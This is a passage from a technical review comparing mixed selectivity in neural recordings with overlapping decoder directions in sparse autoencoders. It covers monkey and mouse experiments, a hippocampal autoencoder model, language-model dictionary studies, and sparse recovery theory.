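There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign the 24 conditions to two classes. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these a linear classifier could learn and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension of the responses. This formula is an approximation for large numbers of conditions. For the four corners of a square, it gives log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8, but the true dimension is 3.

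The classifier had to succeed on trials it hadn't been trained on. Otherwise, noise would inflate the estimate, because random fluctuations push points out of the plane they belong in, and a classifier can fit the fluctuations in its training trials even though they won't recur.

During the delay after the second object, the estimated number of dimensions reached the maximum of 24. Reaching it required more than the 237 recorded neurons, so the researchers generated extra ones by swapping the object labels in the recorded responses, after checking that the swapping didn't itself add dimensions. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same level of noise, the estimate stayed below 8, the theoretical maximum for pure selectivity. The four possible first objects contribute three dimensions, the four possible second objects another three, and the task and the offset one each.

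Rigotti and colleagues also added noise to each neuron so that its average response was the same in both tasks. A decoder could still identify which task the monkey was doing from the activity of the whole population. The information was in how the neurons responded to particular combinations, as with the exclusive-or neuron in the table.

The researchers then compared correct and error trials in the recall task, using 121 neurons with enough errors. On correct trials the dimension was close to its maximum of 12. On error trials it was significantly lower, yet a decoder could identify the two objects just as accurately as on correct trials, so the monkeys' mistakes did not come from forgetting what they had seen. This difference in dimension remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part.

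This is good evidence that the nonlinear component is related to performance, but nobody manipulated that component directly, so some other change, such as distraction, could have disrupted both the mixing and the behaviour. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that variability unrelated to the task may be responsible, since neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are more sensitive to it.

### How common is nonlinear mixing?

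Later experiments have produced conflicting results about errors. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to turn left or right depending on the exclusive-or of two visual cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, neurons carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or on error trials than on correct ones.

Dang and colleagues found no appreciable difference. Their monkeys saw two squares three seconds apart and had to keep their gaze still if the positions matched, or look at the second square if they didn't. They tested whether a neuron's response to a square's position depended on whether the square came first or second. This interaction was significant in only 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%).

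Even these low percentages include false positives. At the 5% significance level that Dang and colleagues used, about 5% of neurons with no interaction would pass the test by chance, or about 20 of the prefrontal neurons and 33 of the parietal ones. Only the prefrontal figure is clearly above chance.

The comparison of errors is less conclusive. It required only four correct and four error trials at each of at least three positions, and it measured interactions in individual neurons, whereas Rigotti and colleagues measured the dimension of a whole population's activity. Interactions too weak to detect in single neurons can still add a dimension when they are spread across many neurons. The tasks also differed. Rigotti and colleagues' task involved two objects, their order and two sets of rules, while the other involved a single comparison of positions.

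In humans, Taylor and Xu found moderate evidence of nonlinear mixing using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. Thirteen people viewed objects from eight categories while looking for either an object from the wrong category or an exact repeat. In visual areas along the underside of the brain, changing the task shifted or rotated the pattern of responses but preserved the relative similarity of the categories. In areas towards the top of the brain, changing the task altered those similarities. A significant interaction between task and category can occur in either case, so the test alone does not show how the geometry of a representation has changed.

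### Noise, sparseness and lost accuracy

Nonlinear mixing helps a readout by moving similar inputs further apart. Orhan and Ma (2014) point out in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* that it also separates noisy versions of the same input, which should produce the same response. Suppose a neuron fires when a + b exceeds 1.5. The inputs (0.8, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.7) are close together, but the neuron fires only for the first. Separating them is useful when they are conditions that call for different actions, but harmful when they are two noisy views of the same object.

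Barak, Rigotti and Fusi showed in 2013 that sparseness, the fraction of inputs to which each neuron responds, controls the balance between these two effects. They studied neurons that receive randomly weighted inputs and fire above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes each neuron respond to fewer inputs.

A calculation for such neurons, with normally distributed weights, illustrates the trade-off. In this example, the inputs for two noisy versions of one condition have a correlation of 0.9, and the inputs for two different conditions have a correlation of 0.5.

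- If each neuron responds to half of all inputs, 86% of the neurons active for one noisy version are also active for the other. The two different conditions share 67%.
- If each neuron responds to a tenth of all inputs, the noisy versions share only 69%, but the different conditions share just 32%.

Sparser neurons therefore distinguish conditions better but generalise over noise less well. Barak and colleagues found that the best level depends on the task but was close to a tenth in all the realistic cases they analysed. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, use this result to reconcile the finding that small groups of neurons carry most of the information about a stimulus with the finding that mixed populations have a high dimension, since a code can be both sparse and high-dimensional.

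Mixing can also make it harder to recover the separate variables. In many visual areas, the response to several objects at once is close to a weighted average of the responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma calculated how accurately an ideal observer could estimate the individual objects from such responses. Averaging usually reduced accuracy more than even a large drop in the neurons' responsiveness or a large increase in their noise, and the loss grew with the number of objects.

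A simple case shows why. Let two neurons respond to stimuli s₁ and s₂ as

r₁ = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂

r₂ = (1 − w) s₁ + w s₂

and give each neuron independent noise with variance σ². Solving for s₁ gives an estimate with variance

σ² · [w² + (1 − w)²] / (2w − 1)²

This is σ² with no mixing (w = 1), 2.5σ² at w = 0.75, and 13σ² at w = 0.6. At w = 0.5, both neurons encode the same average, so the stimuli cannot be separated.

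Mixing harms the estimate here because both neurons mix in nearly the same way. If one neuron responds to (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the other to (s₁ − s₂)/√2, both are thoroughly mixed, but the variance of the estimate is still σ². Orhan and Ma also found that mixing does less harm when neurons mix in different ways, and they derived conditions under which it does none. They found that divisive mixing, in which one stimulus scales down the response to another, does much less harm than averaging.

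*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* reaches a more favourable conclusion for a different kind of mixing. It compares neurons tuned to single features with neurons tuned to combinations of features, accounting for the energy each code uses. At least some nonlinear mixing almost always made the code more reliable and efficient. The two results are compatible because a neuron tuned to a specific combination helps identify that combination, whereas an average makes its components harder to tell apart.

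### Geometry that generalises, and how it changes with learning

A high dimension also makes it harder for an animal to generalise to new combinations of familiar variables. Researchers measure this with *cross-condition generalisation*, in which they train a decoder for one variable under some conditions and test it under others. For example, they might train a decoder for the variable a using only trials with b = 0 and test it on trials with b = 1.

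On the square, this works perfectly, because changing a moves the response in the same direction whatever b is. On a regular tetrahedron, it fails completely, because the edge along which a changes when b = 0 is perpendicular to the edge along which it changes when b = 1. A decoder that reads along the first edge therefore gives the same output for both test conditions, even though the regular tetrahedron allows all 16 classifications.

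The tetrahedron that the product neuron produced is an intermediate shape. The two edges are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. A decoder that uses the first coordinate works in both contexts, and all 16 classifications are still possible. A population can therefore combine flexibility with generalisation if its nonlinear part bends the square out of its plane but leaves the two edges pointing in similar directions.

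Bernardi and colleagues (2020) studied neural populations in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of monkeys performing a task with several variables, some of them hidden. Decoders for several of the variables generalised to conditions they had not been trained on. Linear classifiers could also separate the conditions in many other ways using the same populations. High dimensionality is therefore not evidence against an orderly code for individual variables.

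*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tracked neural geometry as two macaques learned a task. On each trial they saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. Reward depended on the exclusive-or of the two. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze steady, but as they learned the rule, they looked away more often on trials that would bring no reward. Recording began in the first session and covered 376 prefrontal neurons in all.

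At first, a linear decoder could read out the colour, the shape and their exclusive-or, and the neurons' selectivity for the three looked randomly distributed. With training, decoding of colour and shape declined, but decoding of the exclusive-or did not. Decoding of the shapes' width (narrow or broad), which did not affect the reward, also declined. Average decoding accuracy across all 35 ways of splitting the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two equal groups fell significantly. By the end, the neurons' selectivity had moved towards a model in which neurons respond mainly to the exclusive-or.

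A population like that model's shows that neurons can have nonlinear mixed selectivity without producing a high-dimensional representation. Every neuron tuned to the exclusive-or has a strong interaction, but if all the neurons respond only to the exclusive-or, the four conditions collapse to two points. A linear readout can then produce just 4 of the 16 classifications, fewer than with two purely selective neurons.

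In this first experiment, the exclusive-or also indicated whether a reward was coming, so the neurons might have signalled only an expected reward. Wójcik and colleagues therefore introduced a second pair of colours that followed the same rule and analysed the activity before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know the outcome. The dimension of this activity again fell with learning, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours to tell which of the two shape rules applied came to work just as well on the other pair.

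The contrast with the results of Rigotti and colleagues may come from the training. Wójcik and colleagues point out that their monkeys faced the full task from the first day and never switched tasks, whereas many earlier experiments built up tasks in stages or alternated between them. A monkey that must keep several rules available has a reason to keep encoding variables that are currently irrelevant. On this account, high-dimensional representations occur during a stage of learning or in response to varied demands, and are not needed for a single, well-practised task.

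### Mixed responses and the angle between directions

All these experiments measure how a unit's activity depends on variables, which in a sparse dictionary corresponds to the activations z. They do not measure the decoder directions D, and we cannot infer anything about the angles between those directions from mixed selectivity in z alone.

Whether two latents have pure or mixed selectivity does not determine the angle between their directions. For example, two latents with activations a and b are both pure. Their directions could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine 0, or (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with cosine 0.6. If the data are x = Dz, the dictionary reconstructs them exactly in either case. Latents with activations ab and a(1 − b) both have nonlinear mixed selectivity, with interactions of 1 and −1, and they can have the same two pairs of directions.

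Linear mixing is equally uninformative about whether directions overlap. In the earlier example with two independent sources, the activation of each perpendicular principal component mixed both sources, while the activation of each overlapping direction tracked only one.

For a given data set, a latent's direction depends on the inputs that activate it, so a claim that overlap reflects mixed selectivity needs evidence about those inputs. The interaction test can provide some of this evidence, but only if the data contain every combination of the variables, including cases where one is present without the other. Neuroscientists design their trials to include all the combinations, but some may almost never occur in a collection of photographs or web pages.

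## The view that overlapping elements show mixed selectivity

The claim that overlapping dictionary elements are a sign of mixed selectivity comes from a model of memory. Amil, Freire and Verschure wanted to explain how the hippocampus can serve both navigation and memory for events. Many hippocampal neurons are *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Amil and colleagues proposed that such cells could arise in a network that learns only to store visual input.

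### An autoencoder trained on views of an arena

The images came from Animal-AI, a virtual arena for testing artificial agents on tasks borrowed from animal psychology. In each of four environments, Amil and colleagues took 10,000 images from random positions and directions, leaving out the strips nearest the walls. They trained a separate autoencoder on each set.

An image has 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the picture, reduce it to 6,400 numbers, and another layer reduces those to 1,000 latents. In the decoder, the latents feed 6,400 units with a ReLU, and three more convolutional layers turn their output into an image. A latent's *kernel* is its list of 6,400 weights to those units, so it corresponds to a dictionary element. The kernels add up as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but their sum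 passes through the ReLU and the three convolutional layers before it becomes an image.

Training minimised

(1/m)‖X − X̂‖² + (λ/mn)‖I − ZᵀZ‖_F

where m is the number of images in a batch (256), n is the number of latents, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second term pushes ZᵀZ towards the identity matrix. Amil and colleagues preferred it to the usual penalty on the sum of the activations because it left fewer latents permanently inactive. They set λ to 1,000 for the sparse autoencoder and to 0 for a "dense" control. Training of both stopped at the same reconstruction error, so the comparison is between two codes of similar quality.

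They also trained a smaller autoencoder on sounds, with 100 latents that feed 2,624 units.

### Place fields, tiles and kernels

To look for place cells, Amil and colleagues mapped each latent's average activity across the arena. They counted a patch as a place field if activity there was at least 20% of the latent's maximum and the patch covered between 3% and 50% of the map. They also measured how much information a latent's activity carries about position. On this measure, a latent equally active throughout a quarter of the arena and silent elsewhere carries 2 bits. The sparse autoencoder's latents developed place fields like those of real place cells, although the network never received its position as an input.

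The latents also divided up the space of images. Amil and colleagues mapped the images in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, and outlined the region that strongly activated each latent. The regions covered the map with little overlap. The audio autoencoder's latents divided up the range of frequencies in much the same way.

The sparse code also had a flat eigenspectrum, meaning the variance of the activity fell slowly from one principal component to the next. Amil and colleagues took this as evidence of a very high-dimensional code. Reinforcement learning agents could use the code to solve four navigation and search tasks, though the researchers caution that they tried only one type of agent.

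The sparse autoencoder had nearly uncorrelated latents but overlapping kernels, while the dense one had orthogonal kernels. Amil and colleagues described the sparse result as mixed selectivity, meaning "neurons learning similar feature combinations". They connected it with Fusi and colleagues' argument that mixing gives the brain high-dimensional representations.

### The case for the inference

The inference is most convincing if each latent stores a whole scene. A scene combines parts, such as a wall, a patch of floor and a reward, and different scenes reuse the same parts. A latent that stores one scene should respond to that combination of parts, and its kernel should contain all of them.

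Suppose two views each have ten equally strong parts and share eight of them, and the directions of all distinct parts are perpendicular. If each view is stored in its own latent, the two latents are never active together, but their kernels have a cosine of 8/10 = 0.8. Each latent also has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because it responds only to the whole combination of parts. The exclusive activity, the overlap and the mixed selectivity all occur because each latent stores a whole view.

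This fits an established idea about the hippocampus. Benna and Fusi (2019), in *Memory compression in the hippocampus leads to the emergence of place cells*, model the region as a memory device that compresses experiences by exploiting the correlations between them. They note that real place cells respond to an animal's speed, its head direction and the presence of objects, as well as to place. A latent that stores a view would also depend on several such variables. However, the memory account does not require the sparsest possible code. The review *Engram Memory Encoding and Retrieval* (2025) describes work suggesting that hippocampal autoencoders store the most when sparsity is only weakly enforced.

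### The same kernels without mixing

Amil and colleagues inferred mixing from the similarity of kernels and did not test for an interaction. Their description of mixed selectivity also differs from the usual one, which concerns a single neuron's responses rather than the similarity between two neurons.

The example with ten parts shows why the difference matters. Suppose the kernels are the same, but the eight shared parts are a fixed backdrop present in every image, and the other two depict an object that differs from image to image. Only the object in view changes, so a latent that responds to one object cannot be mixing two variables, but the cosine is still 0.8. To distinguish this case from the original one, a researcher needs images in which the eight shared parts change.

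Images from a single arena have much in common, including the floor, walls and lighting. If each latent responds to a group of views, the weighted-mean result suggests that its kernel will resemble the average pattern for that group, including whatever all the groups share. In related work on language-model dictionaries, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that when several latents take on the same extra component, the average cosine between their directions rises. A decoder offset could absorb the shared part, but training does not guarantee this.

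Elements can also overlap because they represent neighbouring views. As the camera turns, the image changes gradually, and the network divides this continuous range into pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses a model in which several latents represent one feature and all their directions lie in that feature's subspace. For example, if a feature traces out a circle and twelve latents each cover 30 degrees of it, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87, and directions two steps apart have a cosine of 0.5. Each latent still depends on only one variable, the angle.

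This explanation would predict the tiling that Amil and colleagues reported. It would also predict the learning process they describe, in which the autoencoder groups similar images onto single neurons and draws sharp boundaries between the groups.

Crowding is a much less likely explanation. The image kernels have 6,400 dimensions, enough for all 1,000 to be perpendicular, and the audio autoencoder's 2,624 dimensions are enough for its 100. The image kernels might occupy only part of their space because the images are so alike, but even if all 1,000 lay in 100 dimensions, the Welch bound would only require the largest cosine to be at least about 0.095.

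### Orthogonal kernels in the dense control

Random directions in 6,400 dimensions are almost orthogonal, so the dense autoencoder's orthogonal kernels don't necessarily show that kernels overlap only when the penalty makes them. A typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√6400 = 0.0125, and the largest among all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 random kernels would be only about 0.06.

Amil and colleagues initialized the decoder weights randomly, so the kernels were almost orthogonal before training. Reconstruction alone does little to favor orthogonal kernels, so the dense kernels may be orthogonal because they started that way. Comparing the kernels before and after training would test this.

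The ReLU after the kernels further complicates the comparison because it removes negative values, which can give orthogonal kernels similar effects. For example, the kernels (1, −1) and (1, 1) are orthogonal, but if each latent is active alone, the ReLU outputs are proportional to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. For random kernels whose weights average zero, with no offset, the cosine after the ReLU is typically between 0.3 and 0.4. The dense latents could therefore have overlapping effects on the image even though their kernels are orthogonal.

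Both autoencoders presumably started with nearly orthogonal kernels, and only the sparse one ended up with substantial overlap, so the penalty did change what the latents learned. But it would have produced overlap whether the latents stored combinations of variables or averages of similar images.

### The limits of a batch of 256

The visual autoencoder cannot reach the penalty's target. For ZᵀZ to equal the identity, the 1,000 columns of Z must be perpendicular. Each column has only 256 entries, one per image in the batch, and a 256-dimensional space has at most 256 perpendicular directions. The distance ‖I − ZᵀZ‖_F is therefore at least √744 ≈ 27.3. If no latent is active, the distance is √1000 ≈ 31.6. The audio autoencoder does not have this problem because it has only 100 latents and the same batch size.

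Expanding the squares shows what the penalty rewards instead:

‖I_n − ZᵀZ‖_F² = ‖I_m − ZZᵀ‖_F² + n − m

The matrix ZZᵀ contains the inner products between the codes of different images. Since n − m is constant, the penalty is lowest when the 256 images have perpendicular codes of length 1. Activations are never negative, so no two images in the batch then share an active latent. Several latents may be active for the same image without increasing the penalty. With one image and two latents, for example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both give a distance of 1.

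Over many batches, the penalty slightly favours latents that are never active together, because any two images can appear in the same batch. Suppose each image activates one latent and the images are spread evenly over all 1,000. At the best activation strength, the root-mean-square distance is about 28.2. If the latents instead came in pairs that were always active together, the distance would be about 28.8.

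Amil and colleagues measured low correlations in the trained network, and that result holds regardless of what the penalty could achieve. With 10,000 images and 1,000 latents, many images have to share a latent, and the reconstruction error is lowest if those images look alike, which helps explain what the latents learn.

A flat eigenspectrum is not separate evidence of mixing either. All eigenvalues of the identity matrix are equal, so a penalty that pushes ZᵀZ towards it also tends to flatten the spectrum. Latents that each followed one of 1,000 independent variables with equal variance would have a flat spectrum too.

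### A stronger argument from the activations

A better argument that these latents have mixed selectivity uses their activations rather than their kernels. Suppose one latent depends only on the camera's position and another only on its heading. Amil and colleagues chose positions and headings independently, so two such latents can never be strictly exclusive. If each is active on 5% of the images, both are active on about 0.25%, or 25 images out of 10,000.

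If all the latents were strictly exclusive, those with pure selectivity would therefore all have to depend on the same variable, either position or heading. Latents that all ignored one of these variables could not reconstruct what the camera sees, so at least some would have to respond to combinations of the two.

The argument requires that the two latents are never active together, though, and a low correlation does not establish this. The correlation in this example is zero, and it would be only about −0.05 if the latents were never active together, so one would have to count how often they are. Amil and colleagues' images include all combinations of position and heading, so they are also well suited to testing for an interaction between the two. Such an interaction would not show up in their maps of place fields, which average over headings.

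Whether a latent shows mixed selectivity also depends on how the variables are defined. A latent with a single compact place field is purely selective if position is treated as one variable. If the arena's two coordinates are treated as separate variables, the same latent has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because it responds only to certain combinations of them.

A sparse code can also lead to pure selectivity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to linear combinations of variables. It proves that if the underlying variables are sparse, the best non-negative code under an energy limit has neurons that each follow a single variable. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for concepts that are absent from most inputs, but every camera image has a position and a heading, so the result does not contradict the argument for combinations in the hippocampal model.

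### Separate codes for features and their combinations

Claflin (2026) makes a related proposal about language models in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggesting that overlap between feature directions is "computational structure encoding meaningful relationships between concepts". Researchers usually attribute this overlap to superposition and regard it as interference. In Claflin's account, a network uses the same units to encode both which features are present (*feature identity*) and how they combine (*feature integration*). For example, "surprise" together with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" together with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety.

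To test this, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A second network, a *neural factorization machine*, then used the latents' activations to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Its first part is linear in the activations. Its second part starts by giving each latent i a list of 300 numbers, vᵢ, and computing

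½[(Σᵢ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢzᵢ)²]

where the squares apply to each entry separately. With only two active latents, this equals v₁v₂z₁z₂. The second part can therefore use products of activations, which a linear decoder cannot produce.

Adding this network reduced the reconstruction error by 23%. In a later version, Claflin trained the autoencoder and the additional parts together, and the error was 41% lower than for a plain autoencoder (0.162 against 0.275). The model's predictions also changed less when the reconstruction replaced the original activity. The table gives the improvement over the plain autoencoder in KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted word probabilities move, and in cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the model predicts the actual text.

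| Parts added to the autoencoder | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Nonlinear only | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear part alone achieves 16.5% of the total improvement (roughly 8.6 divided by 51.9) with 3% of the parameters. But adding it to the linear part improves the KL divergence by only one more percentage point. Claflin acknowledges that the two gains largely overlap, and that this may mean most of the computation is simple.

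The linear part is hard to interpret as evidence of integration at all. If it receives the same activations as the decoder, as the formulas suggest, its output is Wz for some matrix W, and the linear reconstruction becomes

Dz + Wz = (D + W)z

A single decoder with the weights D + W could do the same. The parameter count supports this reading. Claflin reports that the integration components make up about 32% of 496 million parameters, or 160 million, the same number as in a second decoder from 50,000 latents to the model's 3,200 dimensions. The large gain may therefore come from differences in training rather than from new information about how features combine. This is difficult to check because the plain autoencoder's reported error is 0.136, 0.275 or 0.367, depending on the experiment.

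Claflin also found that joint training produced two groups of latents, one with small weights and one with larger ones. The latents with small weights contributed relatively more through the integration parts, with a correlation of −0.987 between squared weight and integration share. The correlation with the direct path's share was +0.987, which follows from the first number because the two shares add up to 100%. If the linear part is a second decoder, the reconstruction depends only on the sum of the two sets of weights, so the way training divides that sum between them may have little meaning.

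### Testing for interactions in language models

The most direct evidence of integration in Claflin's study comes from an experiment with two variables, formality and emotion. Claflin trained another sparse autoencoder, with 7,500 latents, on the nonlinear part of the network, and looked for latents whose activity varied with whether a text was formal or informal, emotional or neutral. The most sensitive, latent 4022, showed a highly significant difference (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹), even allowing for the number of candidates.

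Claflin then fixed this latent at different strengths and measured how the model's scores changed for four groups of words, such as formal and unemotional ("therefore") or casual and emotional ("totally"). The effect on a word depended on the combination of its formality and its emotion (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part or a latent that had been insensitive to the texts produced no such interaction.

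This evidence is weaker than it looks from the first p-value. For one selected latent, p = 0.027 could easily be a false positive. The interaction also concerns groups of output words, so an ordinary latent that promoted casual intensifiers such as "totally" and "literally" would also affect one group more than the others, without computing a product of formality and emotion. Examining the texts that most activated the integration latents did not help identify them, because it mostly turned up words like "that" and closing brackets.

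Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, tested interactions on a larger scale. They kept the usual encoder but added products of two and three activations to the decoder. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary sparse autoencoder can either give Starbucks its own latent or combine the latents for "star" and "coffee". The combination would not distinguish the company from a text that mentions both.

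They compared the two designs on four language models, with three methods of enforcing sparsity. With the extra terms, reconstruction error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. But individual latents became better at identifying properties such as a text's topic or language. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about eight points. The gains were smallest for the largest model, Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 0.7 to 5 points.

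The strength of the learned interactions also had little to do with how often the two latents were active together. The correlation was just 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary covariance of activations. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate 70,000 of the stronger pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9 for matching a meaningful combination, such as "genetic" and "mod" in "genetically modified". The results suggest that products of activations can make latents easier to interpret even if they explain little extra variance, although a language model's rating is only a rough measure of meaning.

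These experiments are relevant to overlap because an ordinary dictionary needs extra elements for compounds, and these can overlap with the elements for their parts. If the element for Starbucks is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, for "star", "coffee" and something specific to the company, it has a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each of the elements for "star" and "coffee". A decoder with products can build the compound from the "star" and "coffee" latents, which makes the overlapping element less necessary.

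If most overlap came from storing combinations, giving the combinations a separate pathway should reduce it. Claflin measured the overlap between latents' weight vectors in the joint architecture and found it similar to that of the plain autoencoder. This counts against the idea that integration causes the overlap, but not decisively, because the nonlinear pathway was small and may have captured few of the combinations. Also, if the linear part acts as a second decoder, the relevant directions are the columns of D + W rather than those of either matrix alone.

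## The view that latents are pure and the overlap belongs to the network

Amil and colleagues attributed mixed selectivity to the latents. Many researchers who fit dictionaries to trained networks instead attribute it to the network's neurons. They hold that each neuron responds to several features, and that a sparse dictionary separates these features so that each latent follows one. On this view, any overlap between two dictionary elements arises because the network stores their features along overlapping directions.

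### Mixed neurons and overlapping directions

Suppose a layer's activity is x = Az, where z lists the values of the features and each column of A is the direction of one feature. Each row of A lists how strongly every feature drives one neuron. Whether neurons have mixed selectivity depends on the rows of A, while the overlap between features depends on its columns.

With four neurons and four features, for example, A could be

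½ · [[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, −1, 1, −1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, −1, −1, 1]]

All the entries have the same nonzero magnitude, so every neuron responds equally strongly to all four features. But the columns are all perpendicular to each other. For instance, the inner product of the first two is ¼(1 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 0.

This is a larger version of the earlier example in which a 45-degree rotation made two neurons respond to both features. Rotating any set of directions by R replaces A with RA, and

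(RA)ᵀ(RA) = AᵀRᵀRA = AᵀA

so a rotation can mix the neurons thoroughly without changing any inner product between directions. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions, and not by the neurons' responses, for this reason.

The reverse inference, from overlapping directions to mixed selectivity, is valid for the units whose activity the directions describe. If two columns have a non-zero inner product, at least one neuron must have a non-zero weight on both features, because otherwise every term in the inner product would be zero. In Amil and colleagues' autoencoder, the directions describe the activity of the 6,400 units that the latents feed. Overlap between kernels therefore means that some of these units respond to more than one latent, but it doesn't show that any latent responds to more than one variable.

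Mixed neurons also don't imply that a network has too few neurons for its features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where several features could still end up on the same neuron because the random starting weights favoured it and a pressure towards sparse activity kept them there.

### Directions that are easier to interpret than neurons

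Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for meaningful directions in an image-recognition network (*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*). They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to one another. Their measure of similarity agreed moderately well with human judgements in the early layers of such a network, so they studied an early layer, which had 256 neurons.

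The best directions came from k-means clustering, which sorts activity patterns into k groups and represents each group by its average. These directions scored higher than the neurons and the directions from PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder. Adding the activity of two neurons usually lowered the score, but some pairs gave a direction that was more interpretable than either neuron. Correlated neurons were more likely to form such pairs, though some uncorrelated neurons did too.

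The same method worked on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. Among 449 recording sites, the clusters corresponded to faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. In brain scans of people looking at photographs, clusters carried over from one person to another better than individual voxels did. However, each voxel, a small cube of the scan, pools many neurons, so this comparison is weak evidence about single neurons.

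These results are good evidence that neurons are mixed, but weak evidence that feature directions overlap. The scores were about the same with 128 clusters as with 512, so the advantage did not depend on having more directions than neurons. A rotated set of perpendicular directions could produce the same advantage. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between neurons and clusters in untrained networks, so at least some of it comes from the images and the architecture rather than from learning.

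*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) tested the more specific prediction that if two networks represent the same features but mix them differently, their neurons should match poorly and their latents should match well. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a neuron that follows one feature has a correlation of only 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two others.

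In one experiment, pairs of small networks were trained on the same 64 known features, starting from different random weights. Almost every neuron mixed the shared features differently from its closest counterpart in the other network. Comparing sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons greatly improved the match for networks of 16 and 32 neurons but worsened it for networks of 8, perhaps because those networks had few features in common. Using latents also improved the match between deep layers of larger vision networks, and it improved predictions of human brain responses from such networks. These improvements support the claim that latents are closer to single features than neurons are, whatever the angles between their directions.

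### How a sparse code separates overlapping features

Recovering features doesn't require perpendicular directions. One condition that makes recovery possible uses the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its elements that are linearly dependent. Elements are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with at least one nonzero weight, equals zero.

If the spark of D is greater than 2k, no two different codes with at most k active features can produce the same data point. Suppose Dz = Dz′ for two such codes. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If z and z′ were different, some set of at most 2k columns of D would be linearly dependent, which the condition on the spark rules out.

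Consider again three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

No two of the three directions are parallel, so any two are linearly independent. All three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. This is greater than 2, so when only one feature is active, the data point determines which feature it is and its value, even though every pair of directions overlaps. The same is true of any larger set of directions in the plane with no two parallel, even if two of them have a cosine of 0.99.

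For two active features, the spark would have to be greater than 4, which is impossible in a plane. If features can be negative, the code is ambiguous because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. This ambiguity disappears when features must be non-negative, because two codes for the same point can differ only by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and adding a positive multiple to a non-negative code makes all three features active. The three directions therefore also identify any pair of non-negative features, and the code is ambiguous only when all three are active.

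Donoho and Elad showed that small overlaps guarantee a large spark. If no cosine is larger than μ in absolute value, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Large overlaps don't rule out recovery, but they make it more sensitive to noise. Suppose we know which two features are active, the cosine between their directions is c, and each coordinate of the data has independent noise with variance σ². The estimate of each feature then has variance σ²/(1 − c²), which is 1.6σ² for a cosine of 0.6, 2.8σ² for 0.8 and 50σ² for 0.99. Orhan and Ma calculated a similar loss of accuracy for neurons that average several stimuli.

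A code can also be identifiable even if a particular method fails to find it. If the first two features in the plane have values 2 and 0.5, the inner products with the three directions are 1.75, −0.5 and −1.25. A ReLU turns these into 1.75, 0 and 0, so the second feature is lost. A search for the sparsest non-negative code returns the original values, 2, 0.5 and 0. No encoder with one linear step and a ReLU can recover every pair exactly for these three directions, because the correct formula for z₁ depends on which other feature is active.

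The difference is large at the scale of a language model. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a million features, of which 100 are active at once. A sparse search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a single linear map needs about 20,000. Layers commonly have 4,096 dimensions, enough for the search but not for the linear map. Both figures leave out constant factors, so the comparison is rough.

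### Why a network might represent features linearly

All of this assumes that the network's activity is a weighted sum of feature directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, set out an argument in three steps for why it might be, and for how to recover the features:

1. Training a network to classify its inputs leads it to represent the variables behind those inputs as linear mixtures.
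2. If few variables are active at once, sparse coding can separate the mixtures.
3. The true variables are unknown, so researchers have to judge the result by how interpretable it is.

To illustrate the first step, they compared a vision network's responses to images of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The first two responses added up to roughly the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, and the effect was statistically significant over ten further examples. Adding the pixels of the separate images did not approximate the combined image.

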